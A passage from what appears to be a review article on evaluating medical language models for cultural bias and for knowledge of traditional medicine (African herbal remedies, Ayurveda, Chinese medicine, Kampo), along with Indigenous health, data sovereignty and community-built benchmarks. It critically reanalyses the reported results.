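A remedy can also introduce culture into a case that had none. Some guidance recommends telling medical models to consider diversity, equity and inclusion, and Mardian and Liu tested a similar instruction about disparities on 2,000 questions. One language model labelled the answers, and a second, stricter one rechecked the more serious cases.

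| What the answer did | Share of all answers with the instruction |
|---|---|
| Mentioned a demographic detail absent from the question | 33.1% |
| Chose a different option because of the detail | 2.4% |
| Relied on a stereotype | 0.90% |
| Attributed the detail to the patient | 0.71% |
| Attributed the detail to the patient and changed the option because of it | 0.25% |

Most of these additions were general remarks about populations, such as a disease being more common in one group. If the user asked the model to consider disparities, a correct remark about them should not count as an error. Inventing a detail about the patient is an error, but a much rarer one. In one example, the question describes a 40-year-old woman with a painless swelling in the neck and signs of an overactive thyroid, and does not mention her race. When told to consider disparities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed rates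 of disease in Black and Hispanic women and changed its correct diagnosis of silent thyroiditis to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. According to the judge, 99.8% of the changed options were changes to a wrong answer, which would have lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points if all of those answers had been right before. Either models already answered many of those questions wrongly without the instruction, or other answers improved. When a model attributed an invented detail to the patient, accuracy was only 58%, but models may do this more often on questions they already find difficult.

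The rate of added details ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how the instruction was worded. It was higher in the leading proprietary models (49%) than in models with medical training (19%), perhaps because the leading models follow instructions more closely. Mardian and Liu expect other instructions to have similar side effects. For example, a request to consider costs might lead a model to bring up the patient's insurance. They did not test whether the equity instruction reduces bias when a vignette does mention the patient's group, so it may still be useful in those cases.

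To test the remedy, a tester would run all nine versions with it, without it and with an unrelated instruction of the same length. The gap between groups is not enough to judge the result. For example, accuracy without the remedy might be 90% in the neutral version and 86% for the Muslim man at the mosque, while accuracy with it is 86% in both. The remedy would then have closed the gap by lowering accuracy for other patients, without helping Muslim patients. The comparison should also include the items whose answer should change, since an instruction to ignore religion could make a model overlook the Ramadan fast of the man who takes insulin.

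## Tests of traditional-medicine knowledge

Traditional medicine means health practices rooted in a culture's own theories and experience, such as Ayurveda in India or herbal medicine in much of Africa. Even a well-designed test built on MedQA would miss gaps in a model's coverage of it, because a model can answer nearly all of MedQA's English questions without knowing a single Ayurvedic remedy. Tests of traditional-medicine knowledge look for these gaps by measuring whether a model knows a tradition's remedies and concepts. A few also try to measure whether the model offers them when the setting calls for them, which is harder because a question that mentions herbs already reveals what kind of answer is expected.

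### Matching plants to illnesses in ten African countries

For *Africa Health Check*, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 130 pairs, each matching a herbal remedy with one of ten African countries. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language studies published between 2020 and 2024, and recorded each plant's botanical name, the part people use and the condition it treats. The entries include bitter leaf for fever and malaria in Uganda, dwarf palm for digestive disorders in Morocco and aloe vera for wounds in Zambia.

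GPT-4o turned these entries into multiple-choice questions about patients of random age and gender, and the first author checked them. Each question offers two plants and two Western drugs, and one of each matches the illness. In a published example, a 25-year-old man from Cameroon has malaria. The answer counted as correct is the plant *Spilanthes oleracea*. The other options are dwarf palm, which is the wrong plant for malaria, the malaria drug chloroquine, and the diabetes drug metformin.

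The researchers gave each question to five medical models in three versions:

- With no context, the model sees only the four options and an instruction to choose the most appropriate.
- With full context, it also sees the patient, the country, the illness and a question.
- With misleading context, it sees all of this plus a distracting note after each option, such as "widely used in rural Southeast Asia" after the right plant for Cameroon.

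The table gives the published percentages. The last column, calculated from them, is the share of the plants a model chose that were correct.

| Model | Context | Right plant | Wrong plant | Matching drug | Wrong drug | Right among plants chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 24.8 | 51% |
| BioMistral-7B | Full | 49.5 | 48.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 50% |
| BioMistral-7B | Misleading | 52.4 | 47.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% |
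| OpenBioLLM-8B | None | 26.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 19.4 | 49% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Full | 47.9 | 37.1 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Misleading | 57.7 | 41.3 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 58% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | None | 39.1 | 39.4 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Full | 48.9 | 37.2 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 57% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Misleading | 59.2 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 60% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | None | 27.2 | 28.7 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 49% |
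| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | Full | 47.9 | 37.1 | 12.3 | 2.7 | 56% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | Misleading | 49.4 | 41.9 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 54% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | None | 24.6 | 24.3 | 44.2 | 6.9 | 50% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | Full | 52.4 | 37.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 58% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | Misleading | 56.0 | 39.7 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 59% |

With full context, the models chose a plant in 85% to 98% of their answers. Nimo and colleagues conclude that cultural information steers models towards the local remedy. But the full question was "What commonly used traditional medicinal herbal plant is most appropriate for their treatment?" A model can rule out chloroquine, which is not a herbal plant, without any knowledge of Cameroon. The models may therefore have shifted towards plants simply because they were asked for one.

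The design can't rule this out, because the full version adds the patient, country, illness and request for a herb at once. To isolate the effect of the country, a tester would ask which treatment is most appropriate, without mentioning herbs, and vary only where the patient lives. A second pair of versions could add the patient's wish for a herbal remedy.

The choice between the two plants is better evidence about knowledge, since both satisfy the request. With full context, the models chose the right one 50% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. If each of the 130 pairs of a country and a remedy supplied one independent answer, guessing would usually produce a share between about 41% and 59%. But one answer in 130 is about 0.8%, and the table contains a rate of 0.01%, so the researchers must have collected many more answers. A share of 58% may therefore be slightly better than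 guessing. It is still a poor result, most likely because the models lack knowledge about the plants.

### What the misleading notes changed

The misleading notes raised accuracy in all five models. OpenBioLLM-70B gained the most, rising from 48.9% to 59.2%. Nimo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that superficial cultural cues swayed the model. In the published example, though, the note after the correct plant points to the wrong continent, so a model that followed it should have done worse.

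A simpler explanation is that this version asks for a herb twice. Its warning about the notes ends with an instruction to choose "the aligned traditional remedy". OpenBioLLM-70B chose a plant in 98% of its answers to this version, up from 86%. If the same share of its plant answers had been correct as before, its accuracy would have risen to about 55.6%, and that rise would account for about two-thirds of the gain.

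The table also has identical figures for OpenBioLLM-8B and UltraMedicalLLM-8B in all four columns with full context, although the two models differ in the other two versions. Such an exact match is unlikely, so one row is probably a copying error. The paper's text gives the rate of wrong drugs as under 1% for every model with context, but the table shows rates of up to 6.6%.

The version without context mentions no illness, yet UltraMedicalLLM-70B chose the matching drug 44.2% of the time and the wrong drug only 6.9% of the time. Something in the options must have indicated which drug matched. Perhaps the same wrong drugs recur across questions, or the illness can be inferred from the plants.

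### Two scores for a preference

In a second test, Nimo and colleagues removed the wrong options and compared one plant with one drug. Three of the smaller models received a description of a patient, and the researchers measured how probable each model found the two names as the next words. They call the result the Cultural Bias Score:

Cultural Bias Score = share of prompts in which log P(drug | prompt) ≥ log P(plant | prompt)

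A score of 1 means the model always rates the drug at least as likely, and a model with no preference would score about 0.5. Without examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73 and the other two models about 0.80.

The second score, Cultural Bias Attribution, measures the influence of the cultural information in the prompt. It relies on integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to an output. The steps are:

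1. Take the prompt and a neutral copy without the cultural information.
2. Move gradually from the copy to the original, in the numerical form in which the model stores words.
3. At each step, measure how strongly a small change in each word would alter log P for one of the two names.
4. Add up these effects for every word to get a total for that name, IG.

In theory, the total equals the change that the cultural information makes to the name's log-probability:

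IG(name) = log P(name | original prompt) − log P(name | neutral copy)

Cultural Bias Attribution = share of prompts in which IG(drug) ≥ IG(plant)

Suppose adding "from Cameroon" raises the probability of chloroquine from 10% to 20% and that of the plant from 1% to 4%. The prompt counts towards the first score because chloroquine is still more likely, but not towards the second, because the plant's probability quadrupled while chloroquine's doubled.

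By this definition, a high attribution score means that the cultural information usually helped the drug more than the plant. Nimo and colleagues instead treat a high attribution score combined with a moderate bias score as a sign that the prompt is moving the model towards local remedies. Their formula implies the opposite, so their conclusions about which prompts reduce bias are doubtful wherever they depend on this score.

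The bias score is easier to interpret, but it has a flaw too. Chloroquine is a common word in medical writing and *Spilanthes oleracea* is a rare Latin name, so a model may assign the drug a higher probability in almost any sentence. A neutral control would compare the same two names in a sentence unrelated to treatment. The tester could also try the names that patients use, such as "bitter leaf".

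Prompts still affected the bias score, and word frequency alone can't explain that. Including a few worked examples lowered the score by about 0.05 to 0.20. Assigning the model a role lowered BioMistral-7B's score to about 0.63, but UltraMedicalLLM-8B's remained very high. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect on different models.

### Ayurveda in English and Hindi

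Ayurveda has university degrees and state exams, so testers can reuse official questions. Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *BHASHABENCH V1*, gathered 74,166 questions from Indian exams in Ayurveda, law, agriculture and finance. The Ayurveda part has 16 subfields, including general medicine and the properties of medicinal substances. More than 90% of the benchmark's questions are ordinary multiple-choice items with at most four options, so guessing would score about 25%. These are the accuracies of the four largest models, in percent:

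| Model | Ayurveda, English | Ayurveda, Hindi | Ayurveda, overall | Law | Agriculture | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.75 | 54.73 | 59.74 | 76.49 | 73.50 | 54.97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.25 | 54.78 | 58.20 | 76.68 | 72.70 | 61.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.62 | 48.05 | 52.78 | 68.38 | 69.41 | 71.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.38 | 37.03 | 45.99 | 61.47 | 59.73 | 61.48 |

GPT-4o scored nearly 17 points lower in Ayurveda than in law, which Devane and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of traditional Indian knowledge. But GPT-4o scored even lower in finance, where many questions require calculation. Exam scores depend on the questions as well as the subject, and nobody measured how well Ayurvedic doctors or Indian lawyers would do on the same questions.

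Even so, a coverage gap in Ayurveda is likely. It was the weakest subject for the other three models, although 53% of its questions were rated easy, the largest share of any subject. GPT-4o answered only 66.4% of these correctly. Panchakarma, a set of cleansing therapies, was among the weakest subfields.

All four models also did worse in Hindi than in English. The Hindi and English question sets differ in size, so they can't be exact translations, and part of the gap may come from differences in the questions. A test of language alone would put the same questions to each model in both languages.

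Specialized training has not closed the gap for small models. *AyurParam* (2025) introduces a model with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on Ayurvedic material in English and Hindi. The model outperformed general models of its size but answered only 40.12% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It was also weaker in Hindi and had trouble with Panchakarma.

### Chinese medicine exams

More of these tests cover Chinese medicine than any other tradition, and the results have changed quickly. In January 2024, Zhu, Mou and colleagues gave eight models 140 questions from China's licensing exam for traditional practitioners (*Language and cultural bias in AI*). The four models from Chinese companies averaged 78.4%. The four from Western companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4, averaged 35.9%, and none reached the 60% pass mark.

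That gap has narrowed among leading models. On a larger benchmark, *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 87.6% of 1,832 questions from the same licensing system, compared with 95.5% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. The improvement since 2024 is hard to measure exactly because the newer set includes infectious diseases and medical ethics, which a model can learn from Western sources, while Zhu and colleagues used only basic subjects of Chinese medicine.

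The gap is still wide among small models, which patients who worry about privacy may prefer because they can run on a home computer. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 such models on 38,279 five-option exam questions. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, answered 39.6% correctly, while Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 60.8% correctly with only 1.5 billion. Newer versions have improved, but the gap remains. The best Gemma 4 model in the test scored 44.7%, and the best Qwen3.5 model scored 75.0%.

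Huang and colleagues think the likely reason is that Qwen models are trained on far more Chinese text. The models may have learned more about Chinese medicine from that text, or the text may have included the exam questions, some of which come from an online archive of old exams.

The results give some support to the second possibility. Huang and colleagues used a subset of 4,801 questions to compare models with licensed practitioners. Gemma 3 scored almost the same on the subset as on the full set (40.9% and 39.6%), so the subset doesn't seem much easier. A small Qwen1.5 model with a similar score on the full set scored nearly six points higher on the subset, and Qwen2-7B scored almost twelve points higher (86.7%, compared with 75.0%). Familiarity with the questions would produce this pattern, but a different mix of topics might too.

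Three practitioners answered each of the 4,801 questions. They scored 64.9%, counting a question as correct when at least two of them got it right. Nine of the models scored higher, all of them Qwen models. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question, including the time to label its topic and difficulty, so their score probably understates what they know.

Questions that practitioners found hard were not much harder for the models. Practitioners correctly answered 74.7% of the questions they rated easiest and 40.4% of those they rated hardest. All three practitioners missed the same 616 questions, and Qwen2-7B answered 87.3% of these correctly, slightly above its average. The models' lead over practitioners was largest on questions about regulations, which test memory, and smallest on diagnosis. A high exam score may therefore reflect a different ability from the one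 a practitioner uses with patients.

### From exam answers to prescriptions

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, that exam scores cannot establish whether a model supports clinical reasoning or improves care. They are concerned that the usual scoring methods may not suit how practitioners of Chinese medicine work.

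Hua and colleagues tested clinical decisions as well as exam knowledge. They took 2,000 cases from the records of well-known Chinese physicians. In one task, a model chose the prescription from five options. In another, it wrote the prescription itself. The researchers scored the written prescriptions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's herbs that the physician also used) and recall (the share of the physician's herbs that the model included).

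If the physician prescribed ten herbs and the model listed twelve, with four in common, precision is 33%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 36%.

| Model | Licensing exam (%) | Chose the prescription (%) | Wrote the prescription (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.0 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.0 | 88.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 31.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.1 | 78.5 | 25.4 |

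Hua and colleagues conclude that models are much better at recognizing knowledge of Chinese medicine than at applying it. The difference between the last two columns supports this, because both use the same cases. The answer options also seem to make the task easy, since gpt-oss-120b chose the right prescription 78.5% of the time despite failing the licensing exam.

Chinese medicine treats a pattern of symptoms and adjusts the herbs to the patient. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that one case can have several legitimate treatments, so an F1 of 32% doesn't mean that two-thirds of each prescription was wrong. Two experienced physicians might also choose different herbs for the same patient. Until someone measures how much their prescriptions overlap, nobody can say what a good score would be.

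GPT-5 had a precision of 27.6% and a recall of 39.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 29.6%. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how long a model's prescriptions were compared with the physicians'. By this estimate, GPT-5 listed about 40% more herbs than the physicians did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 about 20% fewer. The two models had almost the same F1, but a longer list creates more chances for a harmful combination.

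*Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* describes a smaller test of eight models, using 150 questions drawn from ten Chinese-medicine guidelines. Here too, the models had more trouble choosing medication and advising on specific prescriptions than explaining theory. All eight were more accurate when asked in Chinese than in English. A Chinese-speaking patient who asks about a herb in English may therefore get a worse answer than if they had asked in Chinese.

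### Kampo in Japan

Kampo is a Japanese tradition of herbal medicine that developed from Chinese medicine. Japan's health insurance covers it, and hospital doctors prescribe it alongside Western drugs. The company VARYTEX (2026) reports that its specialized model correctly answered 459 of 471 questions (97.4%) from a Kampo training text and outperformed general models from Google and OpenAI. This is the company's claim about its own product, and the questions test what trainees should know, not how well a model advises patients.

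A newer benchmark, KampoBench, is closer to a consultation. It scores answers against checklists reviewed by physicians, according to *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). Unlike a multiple-choice question, a checklist can give credit for asking about a patient's other medicines or advising a visit to a doctor.

Writing such checklists takes local knowledge. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 consultations from HealthBench, the large medical test, for use in Japan. They graded the same answers with a machine-translated checklist and with one that Japanese physicians had revised. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the revised items, compared with 7.3% when the grader graded the same items again with the same checklist. Under the translated version, answers got no credit for telling a patient to call 119, Japan's emergency number. Yet the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale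 from 0 to 1, and the models stayed in roughly the same order, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the faulty items.

Some of the most important questions about Kampo concern combinations of medicines. Gunma University's *多疾患併存患者における漢方薬ポリファーマシーの実態と安全性評価モデルの構築* (2026) is a notice about a hospital study of patients who take several Kampo medicines. Each medicine contains several herbs, so two prescriptions can include the same herb. Too much licorice, for example, can lower potassium and raise blood pressure, and diuretics and steroids may add to the risk. To test more than knowledge of what each medicine is for, a good item would describe a patient who takes a diuretic and two Kampo medicines that both contain licorice, then ask what the doctor should check.

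### Knowing a remedy and recommending it

The licorice example shows why models should cover traditional medicine, even in the view of someone who doubts it. Patients take these remedies anyway, and when one mentions a herb by its local name, a model must recognize it to warn about side effects or drug interactions.

Recommending a remedy needs stronger grounds. Africa Health Check marks a model wrong for recommending the matching drug instead of the plant, on the assumption that the two work equally well. Nimo and colleagues say they kept a remedy only if published research showed results and safety comparable to an established Western treatment. Their screening checklist is less strict, requiring a minimum standard of study design but not safety data or a control group. They concede that the two treatments may not always be equivalent.

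The assumption matters most for illnesses such as malaria, which can kill within days. A model that names only a local plant could delay urgent treatment. Chloroquine, the Western option in the published example, also has problems, because the main malaria parasite in Africa has long been widely resistant to it. A doctor might reject all four options and prescribe a drug based on artemisinin. That compound comes from a plant used in Chinese medicine, but it became a standard treatment only after researchers isolated it and tested it in trials.

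The case for offering herbal remedies rests largely on access. Nimo and colleagues estimate that about 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. They argue that advice limited to Western drugs, though not wrong in itself, may have little practical value there. This is another instance of the dispute between consistency and adaptation, and it is harder to settle because there is little evidence for many of the remedies.

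According to Nimo and colleagues, the World Health Organization (WHO) has long encouraged countries to integrate traditional medicine into their public health systems and has published guidelines on how to study such remedies in Africa. The WHO's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, includes patterns from traditional medicine, and the cases Hua and colleagues drew on cover about 81% of those patterns. Trained staff in a health system can check a remedy's quality and dose, so the WHO's support is a weak argument for an AI model to recommend a plant to a patient who is alone at home.

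A test could separate these issues with three questions about the same plant. The first would be what people in Cameroon use it for, which has a factual answer whatever one thinks of the treatment. The second would be whether it is safe with the patient's other medicines. The third would be what to do for a patient, described without mentioning herbs. Clinicians who know both the tradition and local care would have to write the answers to the third question, and should be able to accept more than one. For malaria, a good answer might acknowledge that the patient uses bitter leaf while urging a test and proven treatment the same day.

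Tests should also score safety warnings separately from accuracy, because telling a patient to consult a practitioner does not correct a wrong dose. In the test of Chinese-medicine guidelines, the model Moonshot-v1 added a safety disclaimer to at least 98.7% of its answers, but two DeepSeek models were more accurate.

### What the tests cover

The table below compares the four traditions. It leaves out Korean, Unani, Siddha, Tibetan, Thai and Latin American medicine, for which tests may also exist.

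| Tradition | Region and languages | Question types covered | Gaps in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| African herbal medicine | Ten African countries; English | Matching a plant to an illness; preference between a plant and a drug | Differences within countries; sources in French and Portuguese; practices other than herbs; open questions that don't ask for a plant |
| Ayurveda | India; English and Hindi | Exam questions in 16 subfields | Other Indian languages; consultations; written prescriptions; scores of practitioners |
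| Chinese medicine | China; mostly Chinese, some English | Exam questions; guideline questions; reading records and classical texts; choosing and writing prescriptions | Agreement between physicians on prescriptions; effects on patients |
| Kampo | Japan; Japanese | Questions for trainees; consultations scored with checklists | Effects on patients |

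## Indigenous health and studies with communities

Few tests of medical language models mention Indigenous patients, and those that do usually include them as one group among several. Tests devoted to First Nations, Inuit, Métis or Aboriginal patients are hard to find, though some may exist. One reason is that many Indigenous communities want to decide who collects and uses data about them. Unlike vignette experiments, community studies start with the questions patients ask and the answers they find useful.

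### Tests that name Indigenous patients

The experiment that separately varied labels and context included Indigenous Canadians, and CCBench included fictional Māori users. Two other tests use racial categories from the United States.

Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, advise 84 invented patients who differed in age, sex and ethnicity. Each patient asked 500 questions, which produced 42,000 answers. The questions varied from patient to patient, but each ethnic group had 6,000 of them, enough for most chance differences to even out. In all five medical fields, American Indian and Alaska Native patients received the text that was hardest to read by this formula:

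reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

The model's mental health advice for American Indian and Alaska Native patients averaged −8.7 on a readability scale where plain English scores between 60 and 70. But its advice was hard to read in general, averaging 5.9 for male patients and 4.8 for female patients.

Page layout may explain part of the difference. Kondrup and Imouza also published school grade levels, which combine the same two quantities in other proportions, so the average sentence length can be calculated from the two scores. For female patients it is about 41 words, far longer than chatbots usually write. A program that counted a bulleted list as one sentence would produce an average this high. The model may have given Indigenous patients longer lists, or repeated the phrase "American Indian or Alaska Native" more often, without explaining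 things less clearly. The scores also don't measure whether the advice was correct.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) covers triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Its bias test uses emergency department records and makes 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial labels, including "American Indian". Because every version describes the same patient, a difference in the models' output is easier to attribute to the label than in *Dr. Bias*, but the models ran at a temperature of zero, which can hide a label's effect.

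Testers who ask a language model to write their vignettes may leave Indigenous patients out without noticing. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of teaching cases, cites an evaluation in which Indigenous people rarely appeared in model-written cases about older patients.

### What one label covers

"Indigenous Canadian" covers First Nations, Inuit and Métis people, and the differences between these groups can affect medical advice. A federal programme pays for prescription drugs and medical travel for registered First Nations people and recognized Inuit, but generally not for Métis. An Inuk in a village without road access also needs different advice about when to leave for a hospital than a Métis woman who lives near one in Winnipeg.

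Other countries' labels are just as broad. According to *Australian general practice registrars perceived development of cultural safety for Indigenous patients*, Indigenous Australians speak at least 167 traditional languages at home. If a model does worse when a vignette says "Indigenous", that doesn't show whether it would also do worse with "Cree", "Inuk" or "Métis". A tester could try each of these labels, but a small nation's name might have no effect only because the model knows too little about that nation, which would be a gap in coverage rather than evidence of fairness.

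Outside experts can't judge every part of an answer. A clinician can confirm that a patient has appendicitis, but under the 2019 definition from Australia's health regulator, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander individuals, families and communities determine whether care is culturally safe. *Evaluation of online text‐based information resources of gynaecological cancer symptoms* reports that there is no validated measure of whether health information is culturally relevant to these patients, so a program has no established scale to apply. Its researchers used seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a resource includes Aboriginal artwork, shows community leadership or gives a contact for further support. Several of these suit a website better than a chatbot's reply.

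### When staff mistake illness for drunkenness

In September 2008, Brian Sinclair, a 45-year-old First Nations man who used a wheelchair, went to a Winnipeg emergency department with a blocked catheter. He waited 34 hours without treatment and died of a treatable bladder infection. An inquest heard that some staff had assumed he was drunk and sleeping it off, or homeless and looking for shelter.

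Joyce Echaquan, a 37-year-old Atikamekw woman, went to a hospital in Joliette, Quebec, in September 2020 with stomach pain. Staff assumed she was dependent on drugs and in withdrawal. Shortly before she died of fluid in the lungs, she filmed some of them insulting her. The coroner concluded that racism and prejudice had contributed to her death.

The British Columbia government commissioned a review, *In Plain Sight*, after reports that emergency staff guessed Indigenous patients' blood alcohol levels as a game. The reviewers could not confirm an organized game, but they found widespread stereotyping, including assumptions that Indigenous patients were drunk or looking for drugs. Of the Indigenous people who answered their survey, 84% reported some discrimination in health care. For *Understand the Way We Walk Our Life*, 20 Indigenous patients in the United States discussed their care in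 four focus groups and also linked bias to poor treatment.

In these cases, the stereotype distorted what staff believed about the patient's condition. If a nurse writes "intoxicated" in a note, an AI model may treat it as a clinical fact and miss the infection, even if the note never mentions that the patient is Indigenous. Ordinary vignette tests of AI keep the clinical facts the same in every version, so they can't detect an error that began with a false observation.

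Models do react to this kind of wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, all nine models recommended less intensive care when clinical notes contained stigmatizing language, as clinicians had in earlier research. The result is not specific to Indigenous patients, but a tester could combine the two in a vignette about a feverish man with a blocked catheter:

| Version | Opening words | Nurse's observation |
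|---|---|---|
| Plain | A 45-year-old man | Drowsy and slow to answer |
| Identifier only | A 45-year-old First Nations man | Drowsy and slow to answer |
| Nurse's guess only | A 45-year-old man | Drowsy and slow to answer, probably drunk |
| Both | A 45-year-old First Nations man | Drowsy and slow to answer, probably drunk |

In all four versions, the right next step is to check for a serious infection. If the model misses this step mostly in the last version, it may be more likely to follow the nurse's guess when the patient is First Nations.

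### Data sovereignty

Indigenous populations are often small, so there are few records to build a test from. Removing names may not protect patients' privacy in a village of 200 people, where an age and a rare disease can identify someone. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* (Khan, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 articles and policy documents from 2020 to 2025 and reports that privacy fears discourage people from contributing data, which leaves their group even less represented. Many communities also have reason for distrust, because outsiders have taken and misused Indigenous data in the past.

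Privacy rules protect individuals, whereas Indigenous data sovereignty is a collective right. It means that Indigenous peoples own and control data about their members, knowledge, customs and territories. In Canada, First Nations express this right in four principles known as OCAP:

- **Ownership:** a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns their personal information.
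- **Control:** it decides how others collect, use and share the information.
- **Access:** it can obtain data about itself, whoever holds them.
- **Possession:** it keeps the data itself or chooses who does.

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) apply to Indigenous data worldwide. Canada's national research rules also require researchers to engage with communities when a study involves First Nations, Inuit or Métis people.

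An ordinary benchmark conflicts with these principles because anyone can download it. Once the questions are online, a community can't withdraw them, correct every copy or keep a company from training a model on them. The community could instead keep the questions on its own computers, run the models there and publish only the scores. This would also stop developers from training on the questions, a known problem with MedQA. This approach works well for open-weight models, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

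### Wider coverage or community control

The case for wider test coverage is that patients already use these models. If developers have no test that includes Inuit patients, they may not notice when a new version gives those patients worse advice. A small community can't check every model that a company releases, and its health workers may have more urgent work. Separate tests for hundreds of communities would also be hard to compare.

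Community control has practical advantages as well as a basis in rights. Outsiders tend to write generic details, such as the "community gathering" used to represent Indigenous life in the experiment with separate cues. They may also publish details that a community considers private. In the 2026 review, 15 of the 18 sources recommended involving Indigenous people in designing AI systems. This shows agreement among the sources, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework in practice. They describe the conflict between scale and local fit as a trade-off that health systems and communities should discuss openly and revisit. They also reject a single model for all Indigenous peoples.

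In *Two-Eyed Seeing and artificial intelligence*, Khan, McKinney and Mendez (2025) propose using Two-Eyed Seeing, an approach described by the Mi'kmaw Elder Albert Marshall that draws on the strengths of Indigenous and Western knowledge side by side. Their example of community control is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization that built a speech recognition model and kept the recordings under Māori ownership. The article is a commentary, so it includes no experiment comparing such a system with an ordinary one. It also gives little detail on how an algorithm would incorporate Indigenous knowledge. A medical test could apply the idea by having clinicians assess the diagnosis and community members assess whether the advice is respectful and practical.

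How much control a community needs may depend on the test question. A tester who adds "a Cree man" to a public exam question uses no community data, though Cree reviewers should still check the wording. A test of Cree healing knowledge would use community data, so the community has a much stronger claim to decide whether the test should exist and who may see it.

### A screening tool for Aboriginal mothers

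The Baby Coming You Ready programme in Western Australia replaces the usual questionnaires for pregnant women and new mothers with pictures on a tablet. Aboriginal voices guide each woman as she chooses the images that match her strengths and worries. Indigenous Elders, midwives and other health professionals guided the design. Women had reported that older screening tools made them feel judged, and they had feared their answers could lead authorities to remove their children.

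In *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) used data from 288 mothers to predict psychological distress. A generative model produced artificial patient records to enlarge the training data, and a second model estimated each woman's risk and showed which answers had raised or lowered it. Answers about loneliness, self-blame and pride in family were among the most influential.

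The best version classified 86.7% of women correctly. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose its 20 predictors before dividing the women into training and test groups and reported the best of several models. Wang and colleagues call for testing the system on new patients, under Aboriginal governance, before any clinic uses it. They also note that a small dataset can reflect a distinct community, so adding data from elsewhere might make the predictions less suitable for these women.

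### Health questions from Indian chatbot users

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a benchmark built in three steps. Community members decided what to ask and judged the answers.

1. Representatives of five Indian health organizations described what people ask and what a good answer looks like.
2. Fifteen paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.
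3. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also chose the better answer from each pair.

Many of the questions include family disagreements that a licensing exam would leave out. One person asks whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever, and another has heard that wearing jeans at night makes women infertile. A third says that elderly women at home want babies breastfed right after birth, while hospital doctors prevent it. The elders agree with the World Health Organization, which recommends starting within an hour, so a model that always favoured doctors over tradition would get this question wrong.

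Human evaluators ranked the Chinese model Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, ranked the Indian model Sarvam-M first. Both ranked Llama-3.1-405B last. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, the second judge, both gave almost every answer close to full marks. The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but at only 0.13 with the human evaluators' scores.

Disagreement among the human raters would also lower that correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences in quality, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only 0.5. Still, the choice of judge changed which model ranked first, so a developer should not rely on a model judge's ratings alone.

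Hamna and colleagues deliberately wrote no gold answers, because expert answers are expensive and many of the questions have no single right reply. But a reply can still be wrong, and a wrong one could do serious harm even if it is friendly and clear, as when one person with diabetes asks how to control it without medicine. The evaluators found accuracy hard to judge, and the researchers recommend a separate expert rating for accuracy and safety.

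The 15 question writers were also a narrow group. They were 19 to 36 years old, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university. The health organizations often work with poorer and rural people, whose views informed the benchmark mainly through the interviews.

### Workshops in Latin America

*Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. The analysis excludes an 11-person pilot and covers 50 laypeople and 47 professionals in health or computing. Small groups looked at drawings of people talking and made up a story about a health problem. Telling a story about someone else let participants draw on their experience without revealing anything personal. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, play a character from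 each story, and the groups discussed what a health chatbot should and shouldn't do.

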